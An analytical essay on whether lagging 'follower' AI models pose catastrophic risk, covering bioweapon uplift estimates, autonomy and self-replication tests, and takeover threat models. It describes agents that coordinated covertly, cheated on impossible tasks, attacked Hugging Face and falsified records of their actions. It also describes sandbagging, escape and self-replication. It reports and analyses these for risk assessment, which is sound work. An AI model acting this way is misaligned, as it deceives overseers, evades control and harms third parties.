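Forecasters expect AI's ability to help people with lab work to improve slowly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people with either a strong forecasting record or expertise in virology or biosecurity. Before the trial's results came out, their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Afterwards, most expected a success rate of only 7% in a repeat with 2026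 models and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected to one small trial.

GovAI recommends running a new trial every six months. This schedule would be particularly useful for follower models, because a trial of today's leading models would show in advance what followers will be able to do when they catch up. But followers lag by four to eight months, so researchers who need eight months to run and publish a trial will often report a danger after people can already download a model that poses it.

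### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

An estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests how many people might die if a follower did cross the threshold. Soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, Greenblatt estimated that if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if only closed, well-guarded models had this ability. "In expectation" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

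Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. Greenblatt put the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Taking exactly 0.1% gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000 expected deaths a year, either the added chance of a pandemic or the average death toll must be higher. If the average pandemic killed 30 million people, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". If the added chance were 0.1% a year, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

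A few extreme cases could produce that average. If nine in ten of the added pandemics killed 30 million people and one in ten killed 700 million, the average would be 97 million, and nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths would come from the rarer kind. Greenblatt expects a heavy tail of this sort, partly because pandemics vary so much in severity and because one well-publicised attack might inspire others. The total therefore depends mostly on events for which there is almost no data.

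Experience would be slow to reveal a mistake. Even at 0.33% a year, there would be a 97% chance of no such pandemic in the first ten years. A decade without one after the release of a dangerous model would therefore be only weak evidence that the added risk was zero rather than as high as Greenblatt estimates.

A commenter compared the estimate with the historical record, calculating that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That rate would mean about 2.36 million deaths a year in the 2025 population, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%. The commenter had little idea whether this was too high or too low. The historical average includes disasters such as the 1918 influenza, which struck before modern medicine, so today's natural risk may be lower and the relative increase larger.

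In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median was 0.7%, or 0.4 percentage points more than if AI gave no such uplift.

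An extra 0.4 percentage points of annual risk would produce 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average outbreak killed 25 million people, but 20,000 if it killed 5 million. The question included outbreaks with tolls far below 25 million, so the forecasters' answers are compatible with Greenblatt's figure only if a large part of the added risk comes from outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

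The real trial found a much smaller uplift than the imaginary one. If AI raised the chance of a human-caused outbreak by a factor of 1.4, as it did success at a typical task, a baseline of 0.2% would grow by only 0.08 percentage points. Even that may be too much, because the baseline includes accidents in professional laboratories. This rough calculation suggests that Greenblatt's figure is too high for mid-2025 models. The figure might be about right for a model that made novices several times more likely to succeed, which is closer to what Greenblatt had in mind.

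The number of people who would try is just as uncertain. Greenblatt says the estimate depends heavily on how many would-be attackers are at least slightly competent. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, ten attempts a year would add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, while one attempt every ten years would add 0.001. Laboratory trials can't measure how many people would try, and past attacks may be a poor guide if AI attracts people who would not have considered an attack before.

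Despite the estimate, Greenblatt did not call for a campaign against such releases, because open weights might also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt did think developers should make open-weight models safer by leaving virology data out of training, but guessed that this would reduce the danger only by a factor of two or three, because an attacker could add the data back. UK AISI reports early evidence that such filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, although it is unclear how well this works in practice.

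By Greenblatt's figures, delaying the first such release by six months would save about 50,000 lives in expectation, but only once, while filtering that halved the danger would save about 50,000 every year.

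## Autonomous AI: whether a follower out of control could do catastrophic harm

A criminal who misuses a model supplies the intention, the money and any skills the model lacks. An AI system that has escaped human control must supply all of these itself while people try to shut it down. This takes more ability than helping a criminal, so a follower will probably become useful to criminals well before it becomes dangerous on its own.

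A follower could get out of control in several ways. It might copy itself off its developer's servers, or a customer might give it so much freedom that nobody notices when it goes wrong. Even a model with no hidden aims could get out of control if its weights are public, because somebody could download it, remove its refusals and tell it to spread.

### Surviving alone and improving AI

Two autonomous capabilities matter most here. A model passes the *survival threshold* when it can keep itself running and copy itself without human help. It passes the *research threshold* when it can do AI research well enough to speed up progress.

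A model that could survive outside human control but had no other dangerous skill would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, like a computer worm that adapts when people try to remove it. If the model could also hack, defenders with stronger models could repair the flaws it used and hunt for its copies, so the danger would depend mainly on whether such defenders existed and acted in time. Stronger models help less against a pandemic, so a follower able to start one would be dangerous even if defenders had better models. But it would have to hire or deceive people to do the laboratory work, at least until machines can do it.

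*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two levels of research ability. A company reaches the lower level when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The immediate danger is inside the company, where agents could falsify safety experiments or use its chips for unauthorised work. For the rest of the world, a follower at this level is dangerous mainly if no stronger system can respond to what it produces.

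At the higher level, AI agents could improve themselves or other systems until they were able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They could do this within about a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. The paper sets the computing limit at "less than 100x" what frontier developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues presumably meant a hundredth, since 100 times would be an enormous amount. If so, a follower's developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have ten times what it needed.

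A follower at this level is dangerous in itself, because it could reach catastrophic capabilities even if the leader stayed ahead. Clymer and colleagues compare escaped systems of this kind to "ticking time bombs" because they might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. An escaped follower that could survive but not improve would fall further behind the defenders' models every month. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and say that AI may never reach the higher level.

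### How long a task followers can complete

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the model may finish much sooner.

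Followers have lagged further behind on this measure than on many others. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as autonomous as frontier models from late 2024, which suggests a lag of roughly six to nine months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached that level more than eight months earlier, and GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Mozilla estimates a shorter average lag in task length, of 4.4 months.

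The autonomy of newer followers is harder to judge. As of May 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking was the last Chinese or open-weight model in METR's list of updates. The tasks behind those figures have also become too easy, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading model from September 2026 on the general index that Raschka used, so it may be near that 16-hour limit, but only a test of autonomy could confirm this.

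A lag in months can be converted into a gap in task length. The horizon of frontier models has doubled about every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. At that pace, the leader's horizon is longer than that of a follower six months behind by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If the leader can manage 16-hour tasks, a follower six months behind can manage tasks of a little under six hours. If progress sped up and the horizon doubled every two months, the same lag would mean an eightfold difference in task length. Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3* about Moonshot's July model, which was probably about six months behind. He writes that "the months are denser now," although the model trailed by fewer months than earlier Chinese models had.

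A follower might make up some of the difference by trying again. In a short forum post, louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, calculated that Chinese models could match the best American ones on METR's older tasks by running twice, and would still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

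A second attempt at a task helps less than it would if attempts were independent. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt helps only with the mixed third, so it would raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. Followers may show a different pattern. An escaped model also may not be able to tell which attempt worked, and one visible failure could lead to its capture.

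### Why these tests may overstate autonomy

METR's standard tasks are well specified, and a computer can usually check the answers. Surviving for months while people try to shut it down would be a much messier task for an AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inferred from general benchmark scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Both companies are leaders, so there is little reason to expect followers to do better on real work.

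METR's newest tests also showed that AI models have weak judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system needs this kind of judgement to choose a research direction or decide whom to trust, and the leading models do not yet show it reliably.

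### Tests of self-replication

UK AISI has tested the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on new computers and keeping that copy running. Some tasks require the model to pass an identity check at a financial company or to buy time on a cloud provider's machines. On a set of 11 tasks, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

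The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. UK AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate itself.

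An open-weight follower can skip the first stage, because its weights are available to download. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages, which is generous for the later ones, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. An open-weight model, with only three stages left, would succeed in about 22%. Publishing the weights therefore makes replication somewhat easier but does not remove the hardest stages.

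These results are more than a year old, and followers have probably matched them by now. With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight models would have caught up with the leaders of summer 2025 by spring 2026. Kimi K3's one complete takeover of a simulated company network in July is some evidence of progress towards the survival threshold, because breaking into computers is one way to get computing power. But nobody was defending that network, so the takeover is little evidence of whether a copy could stay hidden from security staff.

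A follower could also perform worse in tests than in use. UK AISI found that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could subtly underperform when told to. It has not found any model doing so without instructions.

### How an escaped follower would pay its way

An escaped model must also pay for the computers it runs on. If it earns the money honestly, it competes with every other copy of itself. Anyone can run an open-weight model for the cost of the computing, so customers have little reason to pay much more than that. An escaped copy would therefore make only a small profit, while a model that could do work no other system could might charge a great deal.

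Suppose a copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,050. If the model spends all the profit on more copies, their number will double about every 14 months. If each copy earned $1,500, the number would double in less than two months. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an honest follower would grow slowly. A model running on stolen computers would avoid this problem because it would pay no rent, but the victims would have a reason to look for it.

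An out-of-control follower might be able to hide more easily than a leading model. Thousands of companies and individuals may be running the same weights for ordinary purposes, so finding a copy on a rented machine wouldn't show that anything was wrong. An escaped leading model would stand out because it should be running only on its developer's servers.

### Whether followers can speed up AI research

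The leader may already have passed the research threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the speedup. If followers trail by six months, one would have a model as useful for research as Anthropic's October models in about April 2027. That date is probably too early, because Anthropic's researchers use internal models stronger than the public ones.

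A good research model is also not enough by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the confidential information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic is right, followers lack both the models and useful knowledge about research methods.

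They also have fewer chips on which to test ideas. A model that proposes a hundred promising experiments a day is less useful to a company that can run only ten. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when the author joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s, a type of data-centre chip. It also reports that Chinese developers can use a larger share of their chips for training, because AI adoption in China started later.

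An escaped copy would have even less computing power, because it would start with only the computers it could rent or steal. It could make itself seriously dangerous through AI research only if AI can improve greatly without many large experiments. Nobody has shown that it can, but followers have a strong incentive to find methods that need less computing power.

### Yudkowsky's argument about ever weaker developers

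Theorists began arguing about whether an out-of-control follower could do catastrophic harm before today's followers existed. A useful test case for their arguments is a follower that is six months behind the leader and whose developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power. Both figures are realistic, since Amazon's Ergo is about six months behind and some Chinese developers spend less than a tenth of what Anthropic does on computing.

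Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity faces a time limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AGI that nobody has aligned with human interests will kill everyone.
2. Chips keep improving, and researchers keep finding and publishing better algorithms.
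3. Ever weaker developers, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, therefore become able to build such a system.
4. If the strongest developers hold back, they only delay the disaster, because somebody else will eventually build it.

Yudkowsky guessed that once the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to within two years. Someone would therefore have to use a safe and powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a lethal one.

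In this argument, a follower's tenfold shortage of computing power gives little protection. If better algorithms keep doubling the value of computing power every eight months, they make up for that shortage in about 27 months. Copying and distillation can shorten the delay, and in the test case the follower reaches the same level after six months. If the lethal level of capability is fixed, a delay of 27 months rather than six helps only if someone uses the extra time.

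The first premise is much more doubtful than the third. The record of followers is evidence that capabilities spread, but not that an AGI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's reasons for the first premise are theoretical. For example, he expects that a system much smarter than people could find ways to kill them that they could not anticipate or stop.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about this, a follower does not always matter. If the leader builds a lethal AGI first, it may kill everyone before the follower's AGI could. If the leader builds a safe AGI that stops other developers, the follower never builds a lethal one. The follower decides the outcome only if the leader holds back, or builds a safe system without using it to stop anyone else.

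Yudkowsky also expects that sufficiently advanced AI systems could cooperate with each other against people. If so, people couldn't count on a stronger system to fight an escaped follower.

### Christiano's argument from resources

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason for more optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He asks whether people could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the future if they controlled 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controlled the other 1%.

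In the argument, which builds on work by Jessica Taylor, the human side is divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, for example by copying its strategy, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI. The AI then keeps its 1% and people keep the rest. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for every way an unaligned AI could gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could do much the same.

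In the test case, the follower's developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the follower took control of all of it, it would hold about 9% of the two developers' total, and a smaller share once other developers are included. An escaped copy running on a few rented computers would hold far less. People on the leader's side would also have better AI to use in copying the follower's strategies. If the assumption holds, an escaped follower would not take over the world, although it could keep a small share of influence.

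Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail. Several of them matter for followers:

- People may not know how to build aligned AI that is as effective as the unaligned kind. The leader's extra computing power would then be of little use, because people could not safely use it.
- People are physically fragile. A pathogen can kill them but cannot infect software, so they need defences that an AI does not.
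- An unaligned AI may be able to manipulate people or threaten them with destruction.
- People may be slow or unwilling to let AI systems act for them, even when an opponent has done so.

Christiano's symmetry argument gives some reassurance about a takeover by a follower but very little about mass killing. The argument is about dividing a fixed amount of influence, and a catastrophe can reduce the total. Someone who controls 1% of the world's resources might not be able to capture the other 99%, but might still be able to destroy much of it. The leader's larger resources help little against such destruction, because copying a plan to release a pathogen does not protect anyone from it.

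### Byrnes's argument that a safe leader may not be enough

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, supposes that a careful developer has built a safe AGI first. If a less careful developer later lets a dangerous AGI escape, the safe one would have to defend the world, and Byrnes is pessimistic about whether it could.

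One reason a follower out of control could do catastrophic harm is that destroying is often easier than protecting. Defenders have to cover every weak point, because an attacker can concentrate on any one of them. Safe AI also works under limits that an escaped AI does not. It obeys laws, respects property and waits for people to approve its plans, and those people may not trust it with the power that a good defence requires.

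The test case can be put into numbers. Suppose that the follower has one unit of computing power and can attack any of 20 targets, such as power grids or water systems. The leader has ten units and doesn't know which target the follower will choose, so it gives each one half a unit. The follower attacks one target with everything it has:

attack: 1 unit
defence at that target: 10 / 20 = 0.5 units

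The defence holds only if each unit of defence can stop at least two units of attack. With five targets, each unit would need to stop only half a unit of attack. Whether a tenfold advantage is enough therefore depends on how many places need separate protection.

Protecting software can take little defence. If 20 power companies use the same program, one repair protects all those that install it. The leader's six-month advantage also makes defence more effective, because a better model can find flaws before the follower does. In biology, each city and hospital needs its own supplies and staff, which more computing power doesn't provide.

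Defenders could also search for the escaped follower before it attacked and persuade the owners of the computers it was running on to switch them off. This would work best early, while the follower had few copies, but people would have to notice the escape and agree to act. If the follower were open-weight, many harmless copies could be in use at the same time, and switching them all off would cut off hospitals, companies and other users who had done nothing wrong.

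Byrnes's argument is strongest if an escaped follower can cause a catastrophe quickly and with few resources, but current tests provide no evidence that followers can do this unaided. The argument is weaker if a follower would need months to gather money and computers, because defenders could use the leader's models to find it in that time, provided they could trust those models to help.

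## The case that only the leader shapes the worst risks

Those who think only the leader shapes the worst risks argue that an escaped follower would usually arrive too late to matter, because by then the leader would have either caused the catastrophe itself or made the world much harder to attack. Byrnes doubts that even a safe leader could protect the world from such a follower. Followers could also matter indirectly, by limiting how long a leader can slow down. Four arguments support the view that only the leader matters, and each has a serious reply.

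### New dangers appear at the leader first

A danger that nobody has seen is hard to prepare for. If AI systems start to behave in dangerous new ways as they become more capable, the leader's systems will probably do so first, possibly before their release and when no stronger AI exists to help.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example so far. On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models build exploits. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in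 about five days. Some tasks were impossible by accident, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of those tasks. Roughly 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked.

The agents cooperated surprisingly well. One coordinated the work of hundreds of others, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the group could learn from the results. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained falsifications, all small. The investigators focused on 7–13 July and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the material.

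OpenAI's own account, which it presented at the Black Hat security conference, covers a longer period. It includes earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

The attack did little damage, but one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions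 of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, another leading company. If a leader's newest model escaped during internal testing, the escape would happen before any follower had built a model as capable.

The reply is that a warning helps only if people hear it and act on it. The public knows the details of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. If a leader kept such an incident secret, the world would be no better prepared for the follower than it had been for the leader. If Amodei's forecast is right, a leader's agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for cyberattacks, so a follower's agents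 could do the same between September 2027 and April 2028.

Some dangers might appear in follower models first. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and large numbers of agents are cheapest to run on followers. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much per task as Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone can also modify an open-weight model in ways that its developer never tried. There is no well-documented case of a new danger appearing in a follower first, but an incident at a follower's developer or on a private computer could easily stay secret.

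### Most of the expected deaths may come from later systems

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, made the second argument in 2025. He thought that open-weight models able to help novices make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but he concluded that releasing them would probably do more good than harm because it would slightly reduce a much larger risk.

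The larger risk comes from future systems that can do all the cognitive work people do. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected share of humanity killed by AI at perhaps 20%. That is 1.6 billion expected deaths in a world of about 8 billion people.

Greenblatt gave two reasons why open-weight models could reduce this risk. Safety researchers outside the big companies can retrain them freely, study versions that never refuse, and examine their internal workings. The models also let the public see what AI can do, which might make governments act sooner and make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help. But open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt considered probably bad.

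Greenblatt did not calculate how large the benefit would have to be, but the estimates imply an answer:

100,000 / 1,600,000,000 = 1 / 16,000

A year of such open-weight models would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it reduced later expected deaths by one part in 16,000. That reduction sounds easy to achieve, but if the models instead sped up dangerous research and raised the later risk by the same amount, they would double their own death toll. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely, and nobody has measured that.

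Amodei is less sure than Greenblatt that open weights help safety research. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. But Amodei's ranking of the risks fits the leader view. The primary concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. The secondary concerns were misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and models that have aims of their own. Amodei considered the openness of a model's weights irrelevant to the primary concern, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret.

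Greenblatt's favourable view of open weights has limits. Greenblatt expected them to become harmful on balance once models could do either of two things:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- survive, copy themselves and adapt without human help

Greenblatt also thought, with less certainty, that open weights would probably be harmful once models could significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. Better access to the leaders' closed models would also weaken the case for open models, because outside researchers could then do much of the same work without open weights.

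The leaders may already have passed the first of these limits, since METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of work done by AI. Once followers pass it too, Greenblatt's argument will count against publishing their weights.

The argument does not show that followers are harmless. A hundred thousand deaths a year is a catastrophe by almost any standard, even if something else might kill far more people. The argument is also weaker in one respect than it was in 2025, because the public has now learned from the leaders' own models that AI can be dangerous and no longer needs open-weight models to learn it. In July 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

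### Faster research could turn months into years

The third argument is that a lag of six months could soon matter far more than it does now. If AI automates AI research and progress becomes ten times as fast, a follower six months behind will be missing five years of progress at the old pace:

gap = 0.5 years × 10 = 5 years

A version of this idea underlies *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. A critic complained that the scenario mentions open source only once, in passing, in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"…* (2025). Kokotajlo replied that a year was already a long time in AI, and that during such an explosion of progress it would be "so long that it means irrelevance".

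Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level of capability, D, in month 0, and its research immediately becomes ten times faster. One follower's research also becomes ten times faster when that follower reaches D. Another follower lacks the chips to speed up and continues at the old pace.

| Progress beyond D (years at the old pace) | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 0 | 5 | 10 |
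| Follower that speeds up at D | −0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Follower that never speeds up | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Six months after the leader reaches D, both followers are behind by five years of progress at the old pace. The faster follower's gap then stays at five years, while the slower follower's gap keeps growing and reaches 9.5 years by month 12.

But both followers reach D in month 6. If D is the level at which a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, anyone can get that help from then on, however far ahead the leader is. The critic asked Kokotajlo how an escaped AI could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth mentioning a year later, when models with the same abilities might be free to download. Both can be true only if the leader's newer systems would make the older ones harmless, which a large lead alone does not guarantee.

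It is also uncertain how much faster research will become. If METR's estimate for Anthropic applied to the whole frontier, six months would now bring about as much progress as a year did at the old pace. When asked for surveys or papers supporting the idea that a one-year lag would become irrelevant, Kokotajlo cited only the research behind *AI 2027*. He said the answer depended on how fast AI improved once it took over research, and that hardly anyone had thought seriously about this.

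More computing power might not widen a lead very quickly. Parrack, of the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Because researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among more machines, this might make the American company's research only 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the two companies started level, the American one would pull ahead, but far more slowly than if its research were ten times as fast.

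A rival could also close the gap without doing the research itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China or another state could erase it by stealing model weights, distilling American models or copying secret methods. Stealing the weights would give a follower all the progress that had gone into them, even if that progress would have taken five years at the old pace. The third argument therefore works best for a leader with excellent security.

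Some earlier forecasts of a widening gap have not come true. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that leading companies would pull far ahead of open models because they had stopped publishing their methods. But in July 2026, Clark highlighted in *Import AI 465* UK AISI's finding that open models' lag in cyberattack skills, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had shrunk to 4 to 7 months. This is not quite as damaging to the argument as it looks, because the gap in skill could have grown even as the lag shrank. If progress had doubled in speed meanwhile, a lag of 4 to 7 months would represent 8 to 14 months of progress at the old pace.

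### Whether a leader could contain followers

The fourth argument is that a leader with much stronger AI could stop followers from doing serious harm. Kokotajlo imagined that in 2028 a small developer might publish a model as capable as the leader's was in February 2027. By then, an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the armed forces. With access to American intelligence data, these systems would probably find any terrorists using the small developer's model to build a biological weapon. If an attack happened anyway, they could work out how to limit the damage. Kokotajlo was not confident in this account and invited the critic to write a different scenario.

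Containment would work only if the leader's systems were safe and in use before the follower arrived. An army of superintelligences with hidden aims would be a much greater danger than the follower. The critic points out that a slowdown at the frontier delays the "superintelligent AI policeman" while followers keep spreading abilities that are already dangerous. A leader that slowed down to make its systems safe could therefore increase the risk from followers for a while.

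Detecting attackers would also be difficult, especially if they ran a downloaded model at home. To do this reliably, governments might have to monitor computers, purchases, messages and laboratories, including those of millions of people who use open-weight models for ordinary work. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considered surveillance on this scale as a possible defence against technologies that let almost anyone cause mass destruction, but recognised that it could enable tyranny.

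Many people would object, because a government that could find every would-be poisoner could also find every dissident. Amodei worries most about governments using AI in this way. Other countries would have even less reason to agree, since a worldwide American system would have to watch their citizens and might act on their territory. Kokotajlo thinks that in the scenario's more dangerous ending, the leader would launch first strikes against terrorist groups and rival companies that posed a real threat, which few governments would regard as a neutral safety measure.

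Physical defence is the last requirement. Containment is more plausible in software than in biology. Amodei doubts that capable AI will help defenders as much as attackers in biology, because an attacker might quickly make a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years in the best case. Even if superintelligent systems designed a vaccine in an afternoon, producing and distributing it would be slow unless machines could do that too.

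Kokotajlo was less worried about the years before 2028 for a different reason. Open-weight models would not be good enough to make a "super virus" by themselves, and few groups would want to make one. Kokotajlo would be much more concerned if there were evidence of, say, ten groups that wanted to make one but lacked the expertise. This reason would apply equally if the leader had no lead, and it depends on the number of would-be attackers, about which there is very little evidence.

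Rival states might not let a leader become strong enough to contain everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hesitate to seek dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard cites a similar warning that China might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

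Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pair deterrence with nonproliferation because they do not expect deterrence to deal with terrorists. Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could help make weapons away from rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would protect their model weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Publishing the weights of a model above the danger threshold would defeat this part of the plan. The strategy thus treats leaders and followers as separate problems, since the threat of sabotage can restrain a government with huge, visible data centres but not a small group with a downloaded model.

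### How followers limit a slowdown

All four arguments concern harm that a follower could cause directly. But a follower could also change what the leader does. A leader that wants to slow down and make its models safer may fear that another company will overtake it. If that fear keeps it from slowing down, followers would contribute to a catastrophe that the leader's model caused.

This complicates the idea of a model that never leads the frontier. Followers have stayed behind while the leaders were moving as fast as they could, but they might not stay behind a leader that slowed down.

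Amodei called for such a slowdown in September 2026. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, in Amodei's judgement, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what could go wrong. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent that time on making AI safe. The plan had three steps:

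1. Outside inspectors would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Followers limit the second step. Bauschard summarises Amodei's position as being that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In November, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead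 of Chinese models. On those figures, a slowdown of a year or two would use up the lead and could leave America as much as 18 months behind.

### How much delay a lead can buy

A leader can delay its own progress by no more than the length of its lead before a follower catches up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halves its pace while the follower continues at full speed. The follower catches up after 12 months. By then the leader has made six months of progress in a year, so it has delayed itself by six months, the same as its original lead. A gentler slowdown would last longer but would still delay the leader by only six months in total.

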